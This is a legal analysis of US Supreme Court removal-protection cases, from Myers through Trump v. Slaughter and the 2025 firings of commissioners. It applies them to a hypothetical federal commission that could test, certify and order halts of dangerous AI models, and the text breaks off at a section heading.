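# For-Cause Removal Protection for Agency Heads after Seila Law and Trump v. Slaughter, and What It Means for an AI Evaluator

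## What for-cause protection is and why an AI evaluator might need it

For-cause removal protection in United States federal law allows the President to dismiss an official only for reasons listed in a statute, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The alternative is at-will removal, for any reason or none. Congress has mostly given the protection to members of regulatory commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Lawyers call these bodies independent agencies because, for most of the past century, their leaders could disagree with a President and keep their posts.

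On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause, because they exercise executive power, which Article II of the Constitution vests in the President. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

Both rulings affect any plan for a strong public AI evaluator, a body that tests advanced AI systems and reports whether they have reached a defined level of danger. The Commerce Department already has a testing body, but a stronger one might also have halt power, the legal authority to order a developer to stop training, releasing or running an AI system. A commission with that power could shut down a company's main product with a single vote, and removal law determines whether the President could fire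 the commissioners for that vote.

### Appointment, supervision and dismissal

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates the head of an agency and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee. The Constitution has no similar clause on dismissal, apart from impeachment. According to *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, unless a statute provides otherwise, presidential appointees serve indefinitely and the President can usually dismiss them at any time without giving a reason.

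In between, the President can give the agency head instructions, and the head knows that refusing may mean being fired. The White House Office of Management and Budget can use the budget process to influence an agency's policies, and a unit within it reviews draft regulations that would have large economic effects. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* concurrence that a 2025 executive order extended this review to many independent agencies.

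An official's rank also matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The recognized forms of such authority are making rules, enforcing the law and presiding over adversarial hearings. A principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary or a member of the FTC, has no superior except the President, and only the President can appoint one, with the Senate's consent. An inferior officer is supervised by a principal officer, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head make the appointment. Federal staff without significant authority are employees, and the Appointments Clause does not cover them.

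A government employee can become an officer without changing jobs if a statute gives legal force to the work. The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of medical experts that recommends screenings and other preventive care. Until 2010 it only gave advice, and its members were employees. The Affordable Care Act then required private insurers to pay in full for certain services the panel recommended, which made issuing those recommendations an exercise of significant authority. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court classed the members as inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. AI testing is a close parallel. A report that a model can help someone build a weapon is advice if it has no legal consequences, but if a statute requires the developer to stop once the report appears,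 the evaluators who wrote it are probably officers.

### What a for-cause clause adds

The standard wording goes back to the 1887 act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. Congress used it again for the FTC in 1914, and the FTC's version is now in section 41 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*. Under that section, the President appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent and may remove any of them "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The word "only" does not appear, but the courts have read the three grounds as a closed list, which does not include disagreement over policy.

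A fixed term without a for-cause clause protects an official much less. According to the Congressional Research Service, a term of years by itself may inhibit a removal but cannot prevent one. Even a for-cause clause does not physically keep anyone in office. Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz describe it as a political deterrent in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013). Every dismissal hurts a President politically, so he will go ahead only when he expects to gain more than he loses. The clause increases what he stands to lose because he must publicly accuse the official of something specific, and the official can then challenge the accusation in court.

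How hard it is to remove an official depends on the statute's wording. Datla and Revesz rank a bare "good cause" standard as the weakest protection and the FTC's three grounds as stronger. Congress went further for members of the board that oversees company auditors, requiring willful violations, willful abuse of authority or an unjustified failure to perform duties. A few statutes, including the one for the National Labor Relations Board, also require notice and a hearing. When Datla and Revesz wrote, the scope of the three FTC grounds was still unsettled because the Supreme Court had never defined them. Some scholars thought that consistently foolish policy choices might qualify, which would give a President considerable room to remove officials.

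Such clauses are less common than the term "independent agency" suggests. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted 33 executive-branch boards and commissions with at least one full-time member whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Only 16 had a for-cause clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, has none, but for decades Presidents and courts treated its members as removable only for cause.

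That history raises a doubt about whether the clause has any effect, since convention seems to have provided the same protection. The audit-oversight board offers some evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* compares early departures there with those at similar agencies, and attributes an increase of more than 300% between 2018 and 2022 to the courts' removal of the board's protection. The departures include the firing of every member after the November 2020 election. The board has only five seats, so the percentage is based on few people. The article suggests that removal restrictions once duplicated a political norm against interference, and began to matter when the norm weakened. If that is right, the long quiet period before 2018 is a poor guide to how a President would treat an AI evaluator now.

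### The other features of independence

Removal protection is one of seven features that Datla and Revesz looked for in the statutes of 81 agencies. The others are fixed terms, a multimember structure, party balance, control over litigation, direct communication with Congress on budgets and legislation, and the power to decide cases in-house. No feature appeared in every agency that people regard as independent. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum from independent to executive.

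The FTC shows how several of these work. Its first five members had terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and their successors get seven, so the seats open in different years. If everyone serves a full term, between two and four seats open during a President's four-year term, so a President may leave office without having filled a majority. No more than three members may belong to the same party. Members also deliberate as a group, and when one leaves, the others still have some memory of past cases. But a group decides more slowly, which would matter more for a body that might have to stop a dangerous system within days.

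Control over lawyers and money is less visible but can determine whether an agency can act on its views. The FTC may hire its own attorneys and experts. An agency that must ask the Department of Justice to represent it can find that the President's lawyers decline to make its argument. In his last months in office, President George H. W. Bush threatened to remove the governors of the Postal Service in a dispute over their authority to go to court without the department. A district court issued an injunction against him, and an appeals court later ruled that the Postal Service did have that authority, so no court had to decide whether he could have fired the governors. An agency that can send its budget request directly to Congress also has less to fear from the White House budget office.

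Even the FTC was never completely insulated from presidential control. The President picks the chair, who under a 1950 reorganization plan hires and supervises most of the staff, distributes the work and controls spending, within policies that the full commission sets.

The features also depend on one another. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter* for herself and two colleagues, argued that the others lose much of their force once the President can fire members at will. He can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term lasts only as long as he likes. The FTC had two members left when she wrote. Section 41 makes such removals easier, because it lets the remaining commissioners use all of the commission's powers however many seats are empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal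 Protections* (2026) notes that many other commissions also have no quorum set by statute, meaning a minimum number of members who must be present before the body can act.

### The case for and against insulating an AI evaluator

Suppose an evaluator's staff conclude that the newest model from the country's leading AI company has crossed a danger threshold, and the law then requires a halt. The company stands to lose its main product, and its investors stand to lose a great deal of money. Officials elsewhere in the government may fear that a foreign rival will take the lead. All of them have reason to appeal to the President, who has reason to listen to them.

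The result of a safety test depends on many choices, including which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and how much uncertainty to accept before deciding that a threshold has been crossed. Nobody has to ask for a false report, because an agency head who wants to keep the job can make each of these choices in the company's favor and sign a report in which every sentence is true. In 1935 the Supreme Court wrote that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. Sotomayor's dissent quotes the line with approval. This argument about incentives draws on experience with other agencies, but it does not depend on anything specific to them.

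A President might also press an evaluator to find danger in the models of a company that had crossed him. Sotomayor describes party balance and removal protection as guards against both favors for allies and attacks on enemies. Gorsuch, who voted the other way, also worried that a business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency but not a coordinated campaign by several.

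The argument against protection is that someone voters can remove should answer for a decision this large. Halting a leading AI developer could affect jobs, share prices and national defense, and people would reasonably disagree about how much risk justifies it. Testers can estimate the risk, but how much of it a country should bear is a political question, and expertise in machine learning gives no one a special right to answer it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his majority opinion that when officials answer to the President and use their power badly, the public knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire." If five protected commissioners make the decision, the public can't fire any of them, at least not soon.

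Roberts also denied that such officials escape politics, arguing that they often exchange dependence on the President for dependence on Congress, which controls their funding and can call them to hearings. Gorsuch added that the neutral expert was something of a myth from the start. William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925, was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close ties to lumber interests that the commission had investigated. Datla and Revesz report that by the 1960s it was clear that independent agencies, much like ordinary ones, suffered from capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. An AI evaluator would be exposed to capture too, since many of the people able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or may hope to.

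Sotomayor replied that for-cause protection leaves plenty of accountability in place. The President still appoints the members, names the chair, and can dismiss anyone who neglects the job. The FTC's priorities shifted noticeably from one administration to the next. Her argument is a fair response to the charge that commissioners answer to nobody, but it is weaker when applied to a halt order, where a single decision may matter more than years of gradual influence.

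The case for shielding an evaluator from political pressure is strongest for its findings, which should be the same whoever is President. Accountability matters most in deciding whether to order a halt, because someone must weigh a danger against large and certain losses. A statute could assign both tasks to the same people or separate them.

### The example evaluator

A concrete design makes it possible to test each ruling. The example evaluator is an imaginary federal commission with five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent for seven-year terms. They have the FTC's for-cause protection, and they hold four powers:

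- (a) to test AI models and publish the results;
- (b) to certify that a model has crossed a danger threshold;
- (c) to order the developer to halt;
- (d) to sue in federal court to enforce the order.

Whether Congress may protect the members depends on which of these powers they hold. Power (d) is the hardest to combine with protection because the Supreme Court treats suing for the United States as a core executive power. Power (c) resembles the FTC's power to issue orders that a company must obey, on pain of penalties, before any court has heard the case, and the majority classed that power as executive too. Power (a) is much easier to combine with protection. Roberts left open the possibility of protecting offices without executive power, and cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and informing as possible aids to Congress's own work.

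Power (b) is harder to classify. A certificate is a statement of fact, and an evaluator that only issued certificates would give no orders. But if Congress wrote the statute so that a certificate automatically triggered a halt, the members would be deciding whether a company may keep operating, much as the medical panel came to decide what insurers must pay for.

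## Humphrey's Executor and Seila Law: the rules before 2025

Between 1926 and 2021 the Supreme Court decided cases about limits on removing a postmaster, a trade commissioner, a war claims commissioner, a special prosecutor, the members of an audit board and the heads of two financial agencies. In the postmaster's case the justices gave the President broad power to dismiss executive officers. Nine years later they exempted the FTC, and lawyers argued for most of the next century over how far the exemption reached. If Congress had set up an AI evaluator in those years, whether it could protect the evaluator's head from removal would have depended on the scope of that exemption.

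### Myers and the President's general power

President Woodrow Wilson appointed Frank Myers postmaster of Portland, Oregon, in 1917 and removed him in 1920, for reasons nobody now knows. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent to appoint or remove such a postmaster. Wilson had not asked for consent to the removal, so Myers sued for his lost salary. Teaching American History's edited text of *Myers v. United States* describes the postmaster rule as a remnant of the Tenure of Office Act of 1867, which Congress passed over President Andrew Johnson's veto to stop him from dismissing most officials without the Senate's agreement.

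In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President alone can remove executive officers whom he appointed with the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote for a majority of six. Article II requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Taft reasoned that the President can't do that without help, so he must be able to choose his helpers and to drop "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible."

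Taft also relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress. The House's draft bill for a Department of Foreign Affairs said that its secretary was "to be removable by the President." James Madison and his allies got the phrase deleted because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and replaced it with a clause that assumed the President already had it. Taft treated this as a reading of the Constitution that every branch of government then followed for 74 years, until the quarrel with Johnson.

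Taft's opinion covered much more than the case required. The Court could have rejected the Senate's claim to a vote on a dismissal without considering laws that let the President remove an official without the Senate, but only for listed reasons. Taft's reasoning counted against those laws too. Even for officials who decide individual cases after a hearing, he wrote, the President might have no right to dictate the decision but could later fire the official because of it. Applied to an AI evaluator, this would bar the President from dictating a vote on a halt order but let him fire an official for that vote afterward.

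### Roosevelt and the trade commissioner

In December 1931 President Herbert Hoover nominated William Humphrey for a second term on the FTC, and the Senate confirmed him to serve until September 1938. Humphrey disliked much of what the commission did and had told the press so. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and wrote to Humphrey in July, asking him to resign. Roosevelt said he had no complaint about Humphrey personally but wanted "personnel of my own selection." At the end of August he asked again, telling Humphrey, "I do not feel that your mind and my mind go along together." Humphrey refused to resign, and Roosevelt removed him on October 7 with a one-sentence message.

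Humphrey insisted he was still a commissioner until he died the following February. His executor then sued for a little over four months of salary, at $10,000 a year. Because Roosevelt had been so frank, nobody claimed that Humphrey had been inefficient, neglectful or corrupt, and the justices never had to define those terms. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the FTC's statute limited the President to the three listed grounds and whether the Constitution allowed such a limit.

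The government had a precedent for its reading of the statute. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Court considered a law that let the President remove customs appraisers for the same three causes, and ruled that he could remove them for other reasons as well. That law set no term of office, so if the three causes had been the only ones allowed, an appraiser who behaved himself would have held the post for life, which no civil officer except a judge had ever done. Justice George Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Court in Humphrey's case, replied that FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, so limiting removal to the listed causes would not give them life tenure. He added that the committee reports and debates of 1914 showed that Congress was determined to keep the commission free of presidential direction.

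The two cases suggest to anyone drafting a for-cause clause that a list of causes is safer when the statute also sets a fixed term. It is safer still with the wording Congress added to the customs law in 1908, which allowed removal for the three causes "and no other."

The constitutional question was harder because Sutherland had to deal with *Myers*. He limited that case to its facts, writing that the Court had decided in 1926 only that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and that whatever else Taft had said was not binding. He concluded that because a postmaster did purely executive work, the rule in *Myers* covered "all purely executive officers" and no others.

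Sutherland then sorted the FTC's work by the branch of government it served. The commission investigated industries and reported to Congress, and some of its reports had led to legislation, so in that role it was a legislative agency. A court hearing an antitrust suit could ask the commission to propose a suitable decree, and in that role it served the judiciary. Its main job was to act against "unfair methods of competition." Sutherland called this partly quasi-legislative, because the commissioners filled in the details of a vague standard, and partly quasi-judicial, because they applied it to particular companies after a hearing. He wrote that any executive function they performed in doing this work was distinct from executive power "in the constitutional sense."

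On that view, the commission was outside the executive branch. Congress had created it to serve Congress and the courts, and a President who could fire its members at will would have a "coercive influence" over it.

Solicitor General Stanley Reed, arguing for the government, had pointed out that Cabinet departments also reported to Congress and decided individual disputes, over immigration, customs duties, public land and pensions. Everyone agreed that the President could fire their heads at will. Sutherland never explained why the same kind of work was executive in a department but not at the FTC, and 91 years later the majority in *Slaughter* relied on that failure when it overruled his opinion.

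Reed also argued that someone enforcing an untried law may need more than honesty and ordinary competence. He argued that the job could require "wholehearted sympathy" with the policy, and that a President should be free to judge whether an official has it. This argument applies well to a new technology. A President elected on a promise to stop dangerous AI systems would accomplish little with five commissioners who thought the danger exaggerated, however diligent they were.

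But when the justices asked, Reed admitted that if the President could remove FTC commissioners at will, he could also remove members of the Interstate Commerce Commission and judges of the Court of Claims. That court heard suits for money against the United States, so the President could have fired the judges deciding claims against his own government.

The FTC of 1935 was a fairly weak body. It could issue a complaint, hold a hearing, write up its findings and order a company to stop. If the company ignored the order, the commission had to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it, and the company could ask the same court to review it. Sutherland left a great deal undecided. He wrote that there was "a field of doubt" between a postmaster and a trade commissioner, which the Court would deal with case by case.

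### Wiener and a statute with no removal clause

The next case concerned the War Claims Commission, a small temporary agency that Congress created in 1948 to decide compensation claims from prisoners of war, internees and others whom the enemy had harmed in the Second World War. President Harry Truman appointed a commissioner named Wiener, and the Senate confirmed him in 1950. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, President Dwight Eisenhower asked Wiener to resign in 1953 and replaced him when he refused. Wiener sued for his salary up to the day the commission closed in 1954.

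In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), a removed commissioner won even though the statute had no removal clause. The justices held unanimously that Congress must have meant to protect the commissioners, because their only job was to judge claims on the merits. Congress did not want "the Damocles' sword of removal" hanging over them merely because a President preferred his own people. The same kind of inference helps explain why courts long treated members of the Securities and Exchange Commission as protected.

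Under *Wiener*, officials could have removal protection even if their statutes did not mention it, but the decision was otherwise a modest extension of *Humphrey's Executor*. The War Claims Commission paid out money under a short-lived scheme. It made no general policy, prosecuted nobody and could not order a business to stop doing anything.

### Morrison and a different test

By the 1980s, the law on removal relied heavily on the word "quasi," and a case about a prosecutor tested that reliance. After Watergate, Congress had created independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior officials. A panel of judges appointed each counsel when the Attorney General asked for one. Only the Attorney General could dismiss a counsel, and only for "good cause."

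Alexia Morrison, an independent counsel, was investigating Theodore Olson, a Justice Department lawyer who had advised President Ronald Reagan during a dispute with the House of Representatives over Environmental Protection Agency documents. Olson argued that the independent counsel law was unconstitutional. Prosecution is a core executive function, so under Sutherland's categories he should have won.

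In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold removal protection for Alexia Morrison, an independent counsel. Chief Justice William Rehnquist conceded that her functions were executive and that the Court's earlier cases had relied on the labels "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial," but he wrote that those labels no longer decided the outcome. The Court would instead ask whether a removal restriction would "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty," and it would consider an official's functions as evidence on that question.

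Rehnquist gave several reasons for thinking that the restriction did no such harm. According to the Federal Judicial Center, he classed Morrison as an inferior officer because the Attorney General could remove her, her duties were limited, and her jurisdiction covered only matters related to Olson's conduct. She made no policy for the government. The executive branch also had other means of control. A counsel could take office only if the Attorney General asked for one, and no court could review a refusal to ask. The facts he submitted set the limits of the investigation, the counsel had to follow Justice Department policy where possible, and the Attorney General could fire her for misconduct.

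Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He argued that Article II vests all of "the executive Power" in the President, so every officer who uses any part of it must be removable at will. He wrote that the stakes in disputes over the separation of powers are often disguised, "But this wolf comes as a wolf." Rehnquist replied that Scalia was deriving a rigid rule for tens of thousands of posts from very general words.

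The most useful passage in *Morrison* for an agency with power over companies was a footnote in which Rehnquist observed that commissioners with good-cause protection already had civil enforcement powers much like a prosecutor's. The FTC could sue for penalties, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission could seek injunctions and the seizure of hazardous products. Rehnquist mentioned these powers as a comparison and did not rule on either commission.

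The opinion left the scope of the new test unclear. Some of its language applied to any official whom Congress protected. Under that language, a court could have upheld a strong independent agency if the President kept enough control by other means. But much of the reasoning relied on the fact that Morrison was a minor officer with one case. In 2020 the justices had to choose between these readings.

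### Free Enterprise Fund and the second layer

The trend turned in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove members of the Board, which oversees company auditors, and only on unusually strict grounds. The justices accepted the common assumption that the President could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause.

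Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that two layers of protection were too many. If the board did its job badly, the President could not dismiss its members. He also could not dismiss the commissioners for refusing to remove them, unless that refusal was itself neglect or malfeasance. The Court struck down the board members' protection but left the commissioners' in place, so the board continued with members whom the commission could fire at will.

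Congress could therefore have created a constitutional problem by protecting both an AI commission's members and its chief tester from at-will removal, at least if the chief tester had significant independent authority.

### Seila Law and the single director

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It exempted the bureau from the usual appropriations process and put it under a single director, with a five-year term and the same three grounds for removal as FTC commissioners (Congressional Research Service 2020). In 2017 the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm under investigation for its telemarketing. The firm refused, arguing that an official with that much protection from removal could not lawfully make the demand. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the bureau's own lawyers agreed with the firm,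 so the justices appointed an outside advocate, Paul Clement, to defend the statute.

Five justices struck down the protection in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* on June 29, 2020. Roberts, again writing for the majority, began with *Myers*. He treated the President's power to remove executive officers at will as the general rule, and every limit on it as an exception that needed justification. He found only two exceptions in the Court's earlier decisions.

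One exception came from *Humphrey's Executor* and covered expert bodies with several members, balanced between the parties, that did not have substantial executive power. Roberts tied it to the FTC as Sutherland had described it, a body that mostly assisted Congress and the courts. It did not matter whether that description was accurate or what other powers the FTC might have had in 1935. The other exception came from *Morrison*, where Rehnquist had applied a general test. Roberts narrowed that test to a rule for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration.

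The CFPB's director fit neither exception. A single person is not a multimember body, has no colleagues from the other party, and does not build up a group's shared experience. The director also did far more than assist Congress or the courts, and could issue binding rules under 19 federal statutes, decide cases in-house, and go to court for large penalties on behalf of the United States, a power that Roberts called quintessentially executive and that Sutherland had not considered. Unlike Morrison, a minor officer whose power was directed at a few people inside the government, the director made rules that affected millions of private citizens and businesses.

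Roberts then gave two reasons for refusing to create a new exception. First, Congress had almost never set up an agency this way. The clause's defenders found four examples, including the Comptroller of the Currency, who had such protection for about a year during the Civil War, and the head of the Social Security Administration, who got it in 1994. Roberts thought the examples were too brief, too recent or too different to count as a tradition. Second, he argued that the Constitution divides power nearly everywhere but concentrates it in the President, whom the whole country elects, while a protected director held a great deal of concentrated power without being elected.

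He thought the bureau's other features further weakened the President's control. Because the director served for five years, a President could spend most of a four-year term with a director from the other party who opposed the President's campaign promises. The bureau also drew its money from the Federal Reserve, so the President could not use the annual budget to influence it.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor, dissented on the constitutional question. In her view, there was no general rule of the kind the majority described, with a short list of exceptions. The Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, and it lets Congress organize the government through laws that are "necessary and proper." Congress had used that power for two centuries to make some officials more independent than others, and financial regulators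 were among the most common examples. She thought the test in *Morrison*, whether the President could still do his job, was the right one for all of these officials.

Kagan's most practical argument was that one person is easier to supervise than a group, so the majority had it backward if its worry was presidential control. A President who dislikes what an agency is doing knows whom to call when there is one director. With five commissioners on staggered terms, he may have to find out who is responsible and then wait years for a majority. Ballotpedia's *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* quotes her accusing the majority of imposing "a static version of governance, incapable of responding to new conditions and challenges."

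Kagan was probably right that a lone director is easier to supervise than a commission, and Roberts had no very good answer to that. He replied instead that a powerful official whom neither colleagues nor the President can check is a danger to the public. A commission offers some protection against that danger, because a member who wants to punish a company has to persuade two others.

### What a successful challenger won

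When a court strikes down a removal clause, it also has to decide whether the rest of the statute survives without it, a question known as severability. The rest survived in all of these cases, although a company challenging its regulator would want it to fall.

In *Free Enterprise Fund*, Roberts asked whether Congress would have preferred no board at all to a board whose members were removable at will. He found no evidence that it would have, so he struck the invalid clause and kept the rest of the statute. He did the same in *Seila Law*, where the statute provided that the remainder should stand if a court struck down one part. Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh agreed with him. Kagan and the three justices who joined her thought the removal clause was valid, but agreed that the bureau should survive if the clause was struck down. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have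 refused to enforce the demand for documents without deciding whether the rest of the statute could stand.

Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, added that Congress could repair the statute in another way, for example by turning the bureau into a multimember agency. So in 2020 he still treated a commission as a possible route to independence.

Seila Law gained very little from the decision. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Invalidates Restriction on President's Power to Remove the CFPB Director* (2020), a client note, pointed out that the justices had left pending cases for the lower courts to resolve. An appeals court then enforced the original demand against Seila Law because a director whom the President could now fire at will had approved it.

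*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) made such challenges even less rewarding. Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued over an agreement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had a single director with for-cause protection. The agency's defenders argued that it had less power than the CFPB and dealt with only a few companies. The Court held the protection invalid. Justice Alito wrote for the Court that the constitutional rule did not depend on how much power an agency had, and that judges were badly placed to rank agencies by importance.

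But the agreement was not automatically void. Alito reasoned that the directors had the authority to act because they held office lawfully, whatever the rules for dismissing them. The shareholders could get relief only if they showed that the clause had harmed them. He suggested they could do this by showing that a President had tried to remove a director and lost in court, or had publicly said he would remove one if the statute allowed it.

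To overturn a halt order under this rule, the developer would have had to prove that the commissioners' removal protection was unconstitutional and also provide evidence that the President would otherwise have fired them. A public attack on the order by the President might have been such evidence, so the developer would have had an odd incentive to seek one.

Severability also posed a risk for Congress. Congress might give an evaluator halt power only because the President could not remove its members at will. If a court then struck down the removal protection but left the rest of the statute in place, the President would gain control of a power that Congress had not wanted him to direct. To prevent that, the statute would have had to provide that the halt power lapsed along with the protection.

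### The example evaluator under the law of 2024

If the example evaluator had a single director instead of five members, it would have lost a challenge to the director's removal protection in 2024. *Seila Law* covered a director who could order companies to stop and sue them if they refused, and after *Collins* it was no defense that the agency regulated only a handful of AI developers. A director who only tested models and published results could have argued that this was not executive power at all, but that argument was not available to one who also had powers (c) and (d).

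The five-member commission had a serious argument that its removal protection was constitutional, because *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law and lower courts had to follow it even if they expected the justices to overrule it. The example has no limit on how many members could come from one party, and Congress would have been wise to add one to match Roberts's description of a protected body.

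Under the rules before 2025, the commission's chance of keeping removal protection depended on its powers. Testing and publishing, power (a), was close to the investigations that Sutherland had called legislative, especially if the commission reported to Congress. Certification, power (b), could have counted as quasi-judicial if the members heard evidence from the developer and applied a standard written by Congress. The claims commissioners in *Wiener* did similar work in deciding whether an applicant's injury qualified.

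The halt order, power (c), had a precedent in the FTC's orders to stop unfair competition. The resemblance was closest if the order had no force until a court enforced it, as with the FTC's orders in 1935. An order that took effect at once, with penalties for each day of delay, gave the evaluator's commissioners a power that the Court had not considered when it upheld removal protection for the FTC. An immediate order could be useful because a dangerous system might do its damage during litigation.

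Power (d), the enforcement suit, was the hardest to defend. The FTC of 1935 could already ask an appeals court to enforce its orders, and a defender of the evaluator would have argued that the two powers were the same. An opponent would have answered that Roberts had since singled out suits for penalties as executive. A suit for an injunction alone was therefore easier to defend than one that also sought a fine.

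The Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose powers Rehnquist had mentioned in *Morrison*, was the best available guide for an AI evaluator. It has five seats and can order companies to recall dangerous products, a power similar to ordering a developer to withdraw a model. In 2024 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, upheld its members' removal protection under *Humphrey's Executor*. The full court declined to rehear the case, and Judge Andrew Oldham dissented. The Supreme Court later cited his dissent as one of at least five competing accounts of which agencies the 1935 decision protected. Different judges looked for several members, party balance, a modest amount of executive power, or a close match with the FTC of 1935.

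On most of these accounts, a commission that tested and certified AI models, then asked a judge to order a halt, was legally safer than one that ordered the halt itself. It would have resembled the old FTC when it advised courts on antitrust decrees. But it would also have been slower, and the final decision would have belonged to a judge who probably had no experience testing AI models.

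## The 2025 firings of independent commissioners

President Donald Trump began dismissing protected commissioners about a week after taking office in January 2025, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law. When the Supreme Court overruled that precedent in June 2026, the three officials whose suits had gone furthest had each been out of office for more than a year, apart from brief returns.

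### The dismissals

Gwynne Wilcox was among the first officials fired. She sat on the National Labor Relations Board, which decides complaints of unfair labor practices and supervises union elections. President Joe Biden had appointed her to a second five-year term in 2023, and the board's statute allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On February 10, 2025, Cathy Harris learned by email that Trump had removed her from the Merit Systems Protection Board, where she had three years left in her term. The board hears appeals from federal employees who believe their agencies have disciplined or fired them unlawfully. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Harris's lawyers Zelinsky, Bateman and colleagues (2026) trace the board's for-cause clause to the Watergate era. The President could fire members of the board's predecessor at will, and some of them had helped place political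 favorites in government jobs. Congress replaced that body in 1978 and protected the new members from removal without cause.

Two days after Harris's dismissal, the acting Solicitor General wrote to Congress about the removal restrictions. Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* reports that the administration told Congress it would ask the Supreme Court to overturn the 1935 precedent.

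In March, the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, received identical emails. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Slaughter v. Trump* quotes the message from Trump: "Your continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my Administration's priorities." He cited his authority under Article II and did not accuse either commissioner of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Roosevelt had been just as frank with Humphrey in 1933. Slaughter and Bedoya soon lost access to their offices, email and files, and the FTC put members of their staff on leave or reassigned them.

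Bedoya resigned on June 9 because he could not afford to continue without a salary. Ethics rules limited the other work a sitting commissioner could accept, and he was suing on the basis that he still was one. The court then dismissed his claims as moot because it could not restore him to a job he had given up. A commissioner who contests a removal this way needs savings or family support while the case proceeds.

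Trump also dismissed Mary Boyle and the other Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order product recalls.

| Official | Agency | Dismissal | District court ruling against it | Supreme Court stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy Harris | Merit Systems Protection Board | February 10, 2025 | March 4, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
| Gwynne Wilcox | National Labor Relations Board | Late January 2025 | March 6, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
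| Mary Boyle and colleagues | Consumer Product Safety Commission | First half of 2025 | June 13, 2025 | July 23, 2025 |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Federal Trade Commission | March 2025 | July 17, 2025 | September 22, 2025 |
| Alvaro Bedoya | Federal Trade Commission | March 2025 | None (resigned June 9) | None |

These firings were a small part of the total. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that Trump had dismissed "dozens" of officials who had for-cause protection, and that members of at least eight agencies had sued. The others included a nuclear regulator and a member of the board that investigates transport accidents. In nearly all of these cases the government argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional and did not try to show cause. An exception was Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve, whom Trump accused of mortgage fraud.

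### Wilcox's case, stage by stage

Wilcox sued. On March 6, less than six weeks after her dismissal, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the removal protection and ordered the government to let Wilcox do her job.

The government then asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, for a stay, an order suspending a lower court's ruling while the case continues. The court was by then handling Wilcox's case together with Harris's. On March 28, a three-judge panel granted the stay by two votes to one, and both women lost their posts again. On April 7, the full court reversed the panel by seven votes to four and reinstated them. The majority wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly told appeals courts to follow its precedents until it changed them.

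Judge Neomi Rao objected in dissent that there was "simply no precedent" for such orders against officials who use essential executive powers. Her objection had some historical support, since Myers, Humphrey's executor and Wiener had all sued for unpaid salary, and none of their cases led to reinstatement. Judge Karen Henderson, who also dissented from the D.C. Circuit (2025) order, was more concerned about delay, writing that only the Supreme Court could settle the dispute and "the sooner, the better."

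The second reinstatement lasted two days. According to Steptoe's *The Fed Can Stay But the Rest of You Have to Go*, the government went to the Supreme Court on April 9, and Chief Justice Roberts suspended the district court orders the same day. The full Court replaced his temporary order with a longer stay on May 22. Wilcox's wins in the district court and the full appeals court had returned her to office for at most 24 days.

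### What the stays decided

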